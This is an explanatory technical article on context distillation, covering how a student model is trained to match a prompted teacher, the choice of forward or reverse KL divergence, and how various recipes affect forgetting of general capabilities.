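# Context distillation: training a model to behave as if examples were still in its prompt, and what this does to its general capability

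## What does it mean to move examples from the prompt into the weights?

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as if its prompt still contained a text that has been removed. The text may be instructions or a document, but often it is a handful of worked examples of a task. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) named the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In 2026 several groups took it up again, hoping to teach models new things without damaging what they could already do.

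A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next, which together form the next-token distribution. To produce a response, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The distribution depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, so someone who wants new behaviour can change either one.

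Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It can paste four reviews into the prompt, each followed by its label, then add a fifth without one, and a capable model will continue the pattern by labelling the fifth. Without the four examples, the same model might continue writing the review instead, since nothing in the text shows that a label should come next. In-context learning is this change in behaviour in response to examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that whatever the context contributed is lost once it resets.

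The other route is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so as to raise the probability of each token in a set of training texts. For a text $d$ with tokens $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ the quantity to minimise is

$$L = \sum_t -\ln P(d_t \mid d_{<t}),$$

where $d_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. A token to which the model gave probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69.

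### Why not simply fine-tune on the examples?

The company could try to make the change permanent by fine-tuning on its four labelled reviews, but fine-tuning on examples can have a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will give very high probability to 64 as the next number, then 65. When they fine-tuned models on that list instead, the models became very confident about counting once a sequence was under way, given enough fine-tuning, but they never learned to begin with 64, 65 and so on when given an empty prompt.

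Prompting a model with a context $C$ gives $P(X \mid C)$, the probability that the text $X$ comes after $C$. Fine-tuning on $C$ instead changes $P(X)$, the probability of $X$ without that context. Fine-tuning on the list therefore makes texts that resemble the list, and so start at 1, more likely. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the four reviews as one document becomes more likely to write those four reviews, whereas a model with the reviews in its prompt predicts the label of a fifth.

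The counting case is deliberately extreme, and it isn't evidence against a more sensible kind of fine-tuning that applies the loss only to the labels, so that the model learns to go from review to label. This removes the confusion about where the text starts. But the four labels are then the only training signal, and a model with billions of weights can fit them in many ways, most of which wouldn't help it label a fifth review. Askell and colleagues also mention that, in practice, it is hard to fine-tune on a tiny dataset without limiting what the model can otherwise do.

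Context distillation gets round this by training on the prompted model's predictions. It uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's prompt contains the four labelled reviews followed by a new review, while the student's contains only the new review. Each produces a probability distribution over what comes next, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its distribution closer to the teacher's. The procedure repeats over many more reviews, none of which needs a human label. The four original examples are never used as training text; they only affect the teacher's output on other inputs. In the counting case, the teacher with 1 to 63 in its prompt would put its probability on 64, and the student with nothing in its prompt would learn to do the same.

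Traditional distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one. In context distillation, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) explain in *Learning by Distilling Context*, the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the training signal comes from the difference between their prompts. The teacher can be larger, but the method does not require it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls the extra text "privileged context", meaning context that only the teacher has access to. If the examples don't change the teacher's output, the student has nothing to learn from them.

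### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

"Closer" needs a definition. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a teacher distribution $P$ and a student distribution $Q$ over the same outcomes $i$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

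Take a clearly favourable review and three outcomes: "positive", "negative" and anything else. Say the teacher gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The untrained student, with no examples to indicate that a label should follow, gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The divergence is then

$$0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.30} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.40} \approx 0.785 - 0.104 - 0.104 = 0.577 \text{ nats}.$$

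Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, 0.745 nats, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above is the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, while the swapped version is the reverse KL, which averages over the student's. For a whole response, Ye and colleagues average the divergence over its tokens.

The choice of direction affects which mistakes cost most. Imagine a mixed review on which the teacher splits almost evenly, and two students that each get it wrong in their own way:

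| | "positive" | "negative" | anything else | forward KL | reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | | |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| Student B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

Forward KL is much higher for student A than for student B, because A gives almost no probability to an answer that has nearly half of the teacher's. Reverse KL is higher for B, which puts half its probability where the teacher puts almost none. This is why forward KL is commonly called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. Ye and colleagues favor reverse KL, arguing that a student unable to reproduce the teacher fully will spread its probability too thin under forward KL. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the direction matters only to the extent that the match is imperfect,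 as it always is in practice.

### Why anyone would want this

The most obvious reason to move examples into the weights is that they can take up most of the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Askell and colleagues wanted to distil a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, about 4,600 words long. Their models had a context window of 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left only about 1,500 free.

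A prompt also takes computation on every query. According to *UniSD* (2026), worked examples typically add 500 to 1,500 tokens each time, and a distilled student needs none of them. After Snell and colleagues distilled a task description, two good examples and two bad ones, the student needed about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher. *Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest saving, up to 280 times in total computation, but this is an estimate for a prompt of over 13,000 tokens. The rival methods ran out of memory at that length on the test machine, so Choi and colleagues extrapolated by assuming that computation rises in proportion to length. At 512 tokens, where they could measure, the prompted model needed about 10 times the computation of the distilled one and a little under twice the time. Storing and reusing the intermediate results for a fixed prompt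 avoids part of this computation without any training, though the prompt still takes up space in the context window.

Some contexts are too long to fit in the context window. Choi and colleagues split such a text into pieces and train on them one after another. Their 13,000-token prompt was a Wikipedia article about a person rather than a set of examples. When the context is a set of examples, Snell and colleagues give the teacher a different subset each time, so the student can learn from more examples than a single prompt could hold.

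The method also comes from these three papers. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to keep the good behaviour that their example conversations produced without keeping the conversations in the prompt. Choi and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, called their version "Prompt Injection", a name that now usually means a kind of attack on a model. They believed they were the first to distil between a teacher and a student with different inputs, although the Anthropic paper had appeared the year before. Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley, noted that several researchers had discovered variants independently, and treated the earlier versions as special cases of a more general method. They were more interested in learning than in saving computation, and they distilled instructions, step-by-step reasoning and concrete training examples.

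### What "general capability" means

Unlike prompting, changing the weights can make a model lose abilities unrelated to the examples. Deleting the four reviews from the prompt restores the original model, but a change to the weights affects every later query, including requests for code or help with algebra that have nothing to do with films. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

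*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) defines general capabilities as those the model had before the new training, and measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on tests of them. It reports seven tests separately. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) averages over six, and Ye and colleagues use one. The claim that a model kept its general capability can therefore rest on quite different evidence in different papers. An average is the easiest to misread, because a fall of 12 points on one of six tests lowers it by only 2 if the other scores stay the same.

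Six tests come up again and again in this literature:

- IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction.
- MMLU-Pro, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, has 12,032 exam-style questions in 14 subjects, most of them with ten possible answers.
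- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) scores only the final answer, which must match exactly.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), asks for short programs. It has 164 hand-written problems, and unit tests decide whether each program works.
- GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores: 65% for specialists in the field, and 34% for skilled outsiders with access to the web.
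- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone.

Some of these benchmarks detect damage better than others. Askell and colleagues used LAMBADA to look for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by making a model better behaved, and found that the formatting of the passages changed the scores far more than their prompt did. GPQA can miss damage in small models. The four models that Padmanabhan and colleagues trained scored between 25% and just over 30% on it before any new training, and guessing alone would give 25%. When a model starts that close to chance, its score has little room to fall, so a steady GPQA score after training is weak evidence that the training did no damage.

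## How is the student trained?

Every version of context distillation runs the same short loop, starting with a language model, a context $C$ such as a few worked examples, and new unlabeled inputs.

```
teacher = copy of the model
student = copy of the model
C       = the context, e.g. four labelled film reviews

repeat:
    loss = 0
    for each x in a small batch of new inputs:
        y = a text to follow x   # from a corpus, the teacher or the student
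        for each position t in y:
            P = teacher's next-token distribution, given C, x and y before t
            Q = student's next-token distribution, given x and y before t
            loss = loss + divergence between P and Q
    change the student's weights slightly to lower the loss

keep the student; discard the teacher and C
```

In the film review example, $x$ is a new review and $y$ may be as short as a single label. Once $y$ exists, each model needs only one pass over the text to produce its distributions at every position, so the loop over positions does not run the models again. The program then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each of the student's weights rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

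The gradient passes only through the student's distribution. The formula in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* includes an explicit "stop-gradient" for this. Blocking the teacher's gradient matters most when teacher and student share one set of weights, because training could otherwise make the two distributions match by teaching the prompted model to ignore its examples.

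Training can be brief. Snell and colleagues mostly used 4,096 inputs in batches of 16, or 256 updates, and Ye and colleagues made 50 updates of 128 inputs each. In their mathematics and game experiments, Ye and colleagues saved the student every two updates and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, so those accuracies are probably slightly too high.

### What the developer supplies

Snell and colleagues break the set-up into four components that a developer has to choose.

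The *input distribution* is the source of the raw inputs $x$. A developer can draw them from a pool of unlabelled text, generate them by rule, or have a language model write them. In most of their experiments, Snell and colleagues showed the teacher a few sample inputs and had it write more, so they did not have to collect any.

The *teacher template* turns a raw input into the teacher's full prompt, and the *student template* does the same for the student. One task was to translate an English question into SQL, a language for querying databases. Both prompts contained a description of the database followed by the question, but the teacher's also had four example questions with their queries before the final question. In another experiment, both prompts contained the instructions and the examples, and only the teacher's contained explanations of why the example answers were right or wrong,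 so the student could learn only the effect of the explanations.

The student's prompt template usually keeps a minimal statement of the task. Without one, the student tends to perform the task on any similar input, so a student trained on film reviews with no instruction will tend to answer any pasted review with "positive" or "negative".

The *answer extractor* selects the part of the teacher's response that the student should reproduce. For worked examples, it usually leaves the response unchanged. Snell and colleagues needed it for addition of numbers with up to eight digits, where the teacher wrote out its working before giving the sum. The extractor deleted the working, and the student learned to give the sum immediately after the question.

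### Absorbing several contexts

A developer who has more contexts than one prompt can hold can use *simultaneous distillation*, which trains the student on the sum of the losses for all the contexts. Snell and colleagues did this with eight SQL examples, only four of which fitted in a prompt. They gave the teacher random sets of four and averaged its probabilities over eight such prompts.

The student never sees which examples the teacher had, so when different sets lead to different answers it has to settle on a compromise. *Flux-OPD* (2026) derives what the compromise is. Forward KL pulls the student towards the ordinary average of the teacher's distributions. Reverse KL pulls it towards their geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together, takes the root and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two sets of examples disagree about a review:

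| | "positive" | "mixed" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the first set | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Teacher with the second set | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Target under forward KL | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Target under reverse KL | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Under reverse KL, the most likely label becomes "mixed", which was not the top label under either set of examples, because a probability of 0.01 from one teacher almost rules a label out. When the two sets lead to mostly similar predictions, as random samples from the same eight examples often will, the two targets are close.

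*Sequential distillation* distils one context after another, starting each round from the student that the last round produced. Snell and colleagues used it to overwrite earlier training. They first taught a student four classification tasks, giving the teacher the full instructions for each task and the student a number in their place. Then they reassigned the numbers among the tasks and distilled again. When each number came only with inputs from its own task, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was largely recognising the task from the input and ignoring the number. When any number could come with any input, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one.

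In *recursive distillation*, the student from one round also becomes the teacher for the next. Choi and colleagues trained on the pieces of a long text in this way. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) distilled the first of two news items, then put the second in the resulting model's prompt and used that as the new teacher. In the sequential version, the teacher is the original model with only the second item in its prompt, so wherever the first item is relevant, that teacher's targets push the student back towards answering without it. A teacher that has already been trained on the first item avoids this problem, but passes on any damage from the earlier round.

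The same scheme can continue for as long as a model is in use. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model play simple text games and write down what it had learned, then distilled those notes into the model. The improved model played again, wrote new notes, and served as the teacher for the next round.

### Who writes the text?

Training compares the teacher's and student's predictions on some text $y$, which can come from a corpus, the teacher or the student. The source doesn't affect the loss at the first token, because neither model's prediction depends on $y$ yet, so all three sources give the same loss if training covers only a one-token label. The source matters from the second token on, because $y$ then determines which preceding tokens the student learns to predict from.

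Taking text from an existing corpus requires the least compute, because neither model has to generate anything. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the corpus's own next token is not used in the loss. If a review in the corpus goes on to discuss the soundtrack, a teacher with four labelled reviews in its prompt will still predict a label after the review, and the student learns to do the same. But a context that affects only the label has little effect on predictions for the remaining sentences, so corpus text is better suited to contexts that affect nearly everything a model writes, such as a conversational style.

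Padmanabhan and colleagues found a way to use a corpus when the context is a document whose contents the student should learn. They pick several sentences from the document. For each sentence, the teacher receives all the text before it and the student receives none of that text, and training compares the two models' predictions within the sentence. They hide the chosen sentences from one another so that each model can process all of them in one pass.

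When the teacher writes the text, the student is trained on examples of the behaviour it should acquire. Snell and colleagues use this approach, as do Bhargava and colleagues. In the simplest recipe in use, Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, the teacher answers a set of queries with instructions in its prompt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then trains the student on the answers with the instructions removed, without comparing distributions. The company's worked example trains a model to return a two-letter code for the language of a text.

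Fine-tuning on sampled answers has the same target as forward KL if the answers are fair samples from the teacher, but it is noisier. If the teacher gives a review a 0.80 probability of "positive" and 0.15 of "negative", about one in seven similar reviews will be labeled "negative", and the labels will match the teacher's probabilities only over many reviews. Snell and colleagues rejected this version because its gradients are noisy and it discards the rest of the teacher's distribution.

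Text from the teacher has another weakness, which Ye and colleagues call exposure bias. In use, the student continues from its own output. If it makes a slip halfway through a calculation, it may not have learned how to recover, because the teacher's texts may contain no such slips. In on-policy training, the student writes $y$ without the context. The teacher, with the context, then supplies its distribution at each position of the student's text, including the positions after a slip.

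On-policy training takes more computation and time. The student changes with every update, so its old texts go out of date and it must keep generating new ones, whereas a developer can prepare text from a corpus or the teacher once and reuse it. Shenfeld and colleagues report that on-policy training takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the running time of supervised fine-tuning. They generated one response per input because they found that generating several brought almost no benefit. In their experiments and those of Ye and colleagues, students trained on-policy learned the new task better and forgot less.

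Shenfeld and colleagues also change the context itself. Instead of a fixed set of examples, the teacher's prompt for each question contains a worked answer to that question, followed by a request to answer in its own way and show its thinking. The worked answer makes the teacher very well informed, and the request keeps it from simply copying that answer. But the method needs a demonstration for every training input, so it loses one of the attractions of the original method, which could train on unlabelled inputs.

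### Which positions count, and in which direction?

Most recipes apply the loss to the response but not the input. The narrowest option, label-token matching, applies it only to the label tokens, while whole-sequence matching applies it to every token, including the input.

Training the student to match the teacher on every token of a response can teach it unwanted habits. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed that their students sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though only the teacher had been given a text. The students had learned this from the teacher, which often began that way. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed most of these phrases without lowering accuracy, though the researchers call this fix a heuristic.

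A harder case is a response with long reasoning before the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared training with and without the loss on the reasoning, using a teacher with feedback in its context. Including the reasoning in the loss helped on tasks that call software tools, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but hurt in mathematics and science. They attribute the harm to long reasoning being full of redundant checks, formatting habits and wrong turns, which the student copies even though they have little to do with whether the answer is right.

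The direction of the KL divergence has a natural connection to who writes the text. Let $P$ and $Q$ stand for the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole responses, and $P_t$ and $Q_t$ for their next-token distributions at position $t$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}$ means the average over responses that the teacher writes. So forward KL between whole responses is the sum of the forward divergences at each position, measured on the teacher's text. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ throughout gives the reverse KL, measured on the student's text. Snell and colleagues use the first pairing and Ye and colleagues the second.

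Developers don't have to keep to these pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL, but they got the best results from forward KL at each position of the student's own text. The sum over positions is then no longer the divergence between the two distributions over responses, but it is still zero when the two models give the same next-token probabilities at every position the student's text can reach.

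On-policy training also complicates the gradient. Changing the weights alters both the student's distribution at each position and which texts the student will write next, and an exact gradient accounts for both effects. Shenfeld and colleagues tried an estimate that did so and found no measurable gain. Training was most stable with an estimate that ignores the effect on which texts the student writes and sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, even though this estimate is biased in theory.

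The choice between forward and reverse KL may matter less than people have argued. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), when the teacher's distribution is diffuse, or the student has to match it on a very large number of texts for its size, reverse KL stops favouring the teacher's peaks and spreads out the student's probability as forward KL does. For a sufficiently diffuse teacher, both reduce to approximately the same quadratic loss.

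### Should the teacher change during training?

A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target, the original model's response to the context, so the target cannot incorporate anything the student learns during training. Ye and colleagues freeze the teacher by default, as do Snell and colleagues.

At the other extreme, the current student can act as its own teacher, with the context added to its prompt. The target then moves with every update, and small errors can feed back on themselves until training breaks down. Shenfeld and colleagues take a middle course with a moving average. After each update they set

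$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\phi,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $\phi$ for the teacher's, and $\alpha$ is between 0.01 and 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the original weights still make up 36% of the teacher after 50 updates, and the rest is a blend of the students since. In their tests the frozen teacher was stable but taught less well.

Wang and colleagues propose refreshing the teacher every ten updates and freezing it in between. At each refresh, they either replace it with the current student or blend in the student's weights at 40%, about the share a moving average with $\alpha = 0.05$ would take in over ten updates. The teacher keeps up with the student, but its targets stay fixed long enough for the student to learn from them.

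Ye and colleagues also froze the teacher when they tried a larger one, with 8 billion weights, for students with 1.7 and 4 billion. They had found that putting the large model's notes directly in the small models' prompts could make the small models perform worse.

### All the weights, or a small adapter?

Training can adjust every weight, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, or it can keep the original weights fixed and learn a small addition to them, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most of a language model's weights are in large tables called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, and trains only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 weights, under 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the student starts out identical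 to the original model.

Because the addition is separate, a developer can remove it or change its strength. *To be or not to be?* (2023) distils a prompt into a LoRA adapter and scales the adapter up or down to strengthen or weaken the prompt's influence. Bhargava and colleagues, who also train an adapter, get intermediate strengths by stopping training early. In their example, the prompt told the model to always be sad, and the negativity of its answers rose smoothly during training from the unprompted level to the prompted one.

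An adapter limits how much training can change the model, which may preserve its existing abilities but also limit what it learns. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured both effects, though in ordinary fine-tuning on documents rather than in distillation. With one 7-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 14.9 points, while a LoRA adapter lowered it by 4.8. The score on questions about the documents rose from 15.5% to 40.9% with full fine-tuning and to 35.6% with LoRA.

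### Handling a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens

The loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Askell and colleagues used a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a text of 1,500 tokens would need about 98 million probabilities from the teacher alone. Three of the recipes approximate the loss instead of computing it in full.

Askell and colleagues stored the teacher's 50 highest log-probabilities at each position, along with the tokens they belonged to. They grouped the other 65,486 tokens into one category, so the KL divergence compares two distributions over 51 categories. The student learns how much total probability to give the grouped tokens, but the loss doesn't depend on how the student divides that probability among them.

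Snell and colleagues instead drew 100 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and used their frequencies as the target. A token with a probability of 0.15 appears about 15 times, give or take four. One with a probability of 0.001 is missing from about nine in ten of these 100-token samples and overrepresented in the rest. These errors average out over many positions, so this method, unlike the catch-all, provides some information about rare tokens, though it is noisy.

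Ye and colleagues sum the reverse KL over only the 256 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the omitted terms are mostly tiny. The approximation shares a weakness with full reverse KL: when the student gives a token almost no probability, training does little to raise it, even if the teacher gives that token a high probability.

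Shenfeld and colleagues use the whole vocabulary rather than an approximation. They train on fresh text each time, so they don't need to store the teacher's distributions on disk.

### The original recipe in full

Askell and colleagues used their set of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant as the context, followed by a marker that opens a new user turn. After the marker they placed ordinary text, half from the kind of data language models are first trained on and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They put the assistant's label before the Stack Exchange answers to make them look more like the conversations. Each sequence of this text filled the rest of the context window, about 1,500 tokens.

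They then ran a model with 52 billion weights over these sequences once, with the conversations in its prompt, and saved its top 50 log-probabilities for each token. Finally, they trained students to match the saved values without the conversations, using the 51-category KL divergence. They used the same saved data to train students of every size, from 13 million to 52 billion weights.

Using the same teacher for every student saved a lot of computation, but it makes the results for the smaller students harder to interpret. Only the 52-billion-weight student differed from its teacher only in the prompt. A student with 13 million weights was learning both from the conversations and from a model 4,000 times its size, so any improvement could have come from either.

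The table compares this recipe with four later ones. Bhargava and colleagues make the same choices as Snell and colleagues in every column after the first, and train a LoRA adapter.

| Recipe | Context | Who writes the text | Where the loss applies | KL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | fourteen example conversations | a corpus | every token | forward | frozen, 52 billion weights for all students |
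| Snell and colleagues | worked examples or instructions | the teacher | the response, after the answer extractor | forward | frozen copy |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | the earlier part of a document | a corpus | selected sentences | forward | frozen copy |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | a worked answer to each question | the student | the response, without its first few tokens | forward in practice | moving average of the student |
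| Ye and colleagues | the model's notes, or instructions | the student | the whole response | reverse | frozen by default, sometimes larger |

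## Why might matching whole output distributions preserve more than matching the label?

Compared with fine-tuning on human labels, matching a teacher's whole output distribution changes three things at once. The target becomes soft instead of hard, the loss covers every position instead of the label alone, and the target comes from the teacher instead of a human. If the distilled student turns out to have forgotten less, any one of these could be the reason. With the film reviews, a developer could vary them separately:

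| What the student trains on | Target | Positions | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| human labels | hard | label | human |
| labels sampled from the teacher | hard | label | teacher |
| the teacher's label probabilities | soft | label | teacher |
| written answers with reasoning | hard | whole answer | human |
| the teacher's predictions for review and label | soft | every token | teacher |

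Two studies that distilled worked examples applied the loss only at the label. Upadhayaya, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Context Distillation*, put 2, 16 or 32 labelled sentence pairs in the teacher's prompt and compared teacher and student only at the final token, where the answer is yes or no. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, did much the same but also trained the student on the human label.

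For a one-word answer, matching the whole response is nearly the same as matching the label, because the response adds only the token that ends it. The two differ substantially only if the answer is long or the loss also covers other text, such as the review.

### What one target does to the student

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. The student's probability for token $i$ is then $Q(i) = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is that token's logit. Only one part of the forward KL depends on the student, namely $-\sum_i P(i) \ln Q(i)$. Raising the logit $z_k$ changes $\ln Q(i)$ at a rate of $1 - Q(k)$ if $i$ is the same token as $k$, and $-Q(k)$ if it is any other. Since the teacher's probabilities add up to one, the gradient is

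$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_i P(i)\big(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - Q(k)\big) = Q(k) - P(k).$$

The gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of any token to which the student gives a lower probability than the teacher does. A hard label is the special case in which the target distribution $P$ is 1 for one token and 0 for the rest.

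For a review that a human has labelled "positive" and a student partway through training, the forward KL between the two distributions is about 0.20 nats.

| | "positive" | "negative" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gradient with the teacher's soft target | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gradient with the human label | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

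Training on either target raises "positive" and lowers the other labels, but the hard label produces a larger gradient. Once the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the soft gradient is zero, while the hard gradient is still −0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The hard gradient would reach zero only if the student gave "positive" a probability of 1.

In the middle of the review, the next word could be "film", "movie" or something else. Four labelled reviews in the prompt barely change that prediction, so suppose the teacher and the untrained student both give these options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The soft gradient is then zero. Fine-tuning on the reviewer's actual word, "film", gives a gradient of −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the human label gave above, although this position is unrelated to the task.

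A prediction can change even when its own gradient is zero. All positions share the same weights, so an update aimed at the label can also change the probability the student gives "film". If that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the loss covers that position, the gradient on the logit for "film" becomes −0.05 and training raises the probability again. If the loss covers only the label, it has no term that corrects the drop.

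### From positions to whole responses

The divergences at each position add up to the forward KL between whole responses only when the average runs over the teacher's own text. The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence. Since a response's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models splits into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

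When we average over responses drawn from the teacher, the left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses, and each term on the right becomes the average divergence at its position. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*. They also point out that the sum must include the token that ends the response, since responses vary in length.

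With corpus text, the sum is still a reasonable loss, but the equality no longer holds. A student could match the teacher perfectly on human-written reviews and still differ from it on text the teacher would write. Averaging over a response's tokens instead of summing, as Ye and colleagues do, also breaks the equality. Averaging keeps long responses from dominating training but changes how much each response counts.

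*Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that if the target is hard, meaning it gives one stored response probability 1, the forward KL reduces to $-\sum_t \ln Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Supervised fine-tuning on complete answers therefore also matches whole sequences, but it gives the model no information about the other answers the teacher might have given.

A small divergence over whole responses limits how differently the two models can behave on a prompt. Li and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that if the divergence on a prompt is $D$ nats, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, can differ between the models by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, it is 50 points, which is too weak to be useful. The bound applies only to the prompt on which the divergence is measured.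 To extend it to prompts that were not in training, Li and colleagues have to assume that the model's behaviour changes smoothly from one prompt to the next. The bound then loosens with distance from the nearest training prompt, so it would be much looser for an algebra question if the training prompts were all film reviews.

### The case for preservation

On most ordinary text, a teacher with four film reviews in its prompt makes about the same predictions as it would without them. Matching the teacher at every position therefore trains the student to change its answer where a label belongs and to keep its other predictions the same. Matching only the label token trains the student to change its answer but not to preserve its other predictions. Many settings of the weights would give the right labels, and the label loss is equally low for all of them, including any that have ruined the model's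 grammar.

*MixSD* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that training causes forgetting when the target tokens were unlikely under the original model, because learning them requires updates that disrupt its earlier behavior. Tokens that were already likely require little change. A human's answer can contain many unlikely tokens. The teacher in context distillation is usually the same model with examples added to its prompt, so its targets are unlikely only where the examples change its output. If the hypothesis is right, the source of the target could matter as much as whether it is a whole distribution or a single label.

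Matching only the label token may still do little harm to the model's general capability. Training starts from the original model and usually takes small steps, so it tends to end at nearby weights. A loss on one token per review also has far fewer terms pushing on the weights than a loss on two hundred. Only an experiment can show whether the unconstrained predictions drift far enough to matter.

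The protection also extends only as far as the training text. In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse questions about particular people, using an instruction to refuse as the context instead of a set of examples. They also trained on other questions, for which the teacher received no instruction, so that the student would keep answering those as before. When they left the other questions out, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, dropped from 0.642 to 0.017 on a score for the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Llama2-7B, an older model, dropped only from 0.689 to 0.658, still above its score before any of this training. The loss covered the whole response in every case, so on Qwen3-8B, whole-response matching on the new task alone gave the rest of the model almost no protection.

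Adding general text helps even when the main training has nothing to do with distillation. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents cut the model's score on IFEval, the test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was chat answers sampled from the original model, the score was 79%. No proportion of chat data kept the score at its original level. Fine-tuning on the sampled answers is a noisy way to keep the forward KL to the original model small on chat prompts.

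### Does the target have to be soft?

Training on labels sampled from the teacher gives the same gradient on average as training on its soft probabilities, but sampling adds noise. In the worked example, the teacher's sampled label is "positive" 80% of the time, which gives a gradient of −0.50 on that token's logit, and something else 20% of the time, which gives +0.50. The average is −0.30, the same as with the soft target, and the averages for the other two logits also match. The standard deviation for a single label is 0.40, which is larger than the magnitude of the average gradient. Averaged over a batch of 16 such reviews, the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.10.

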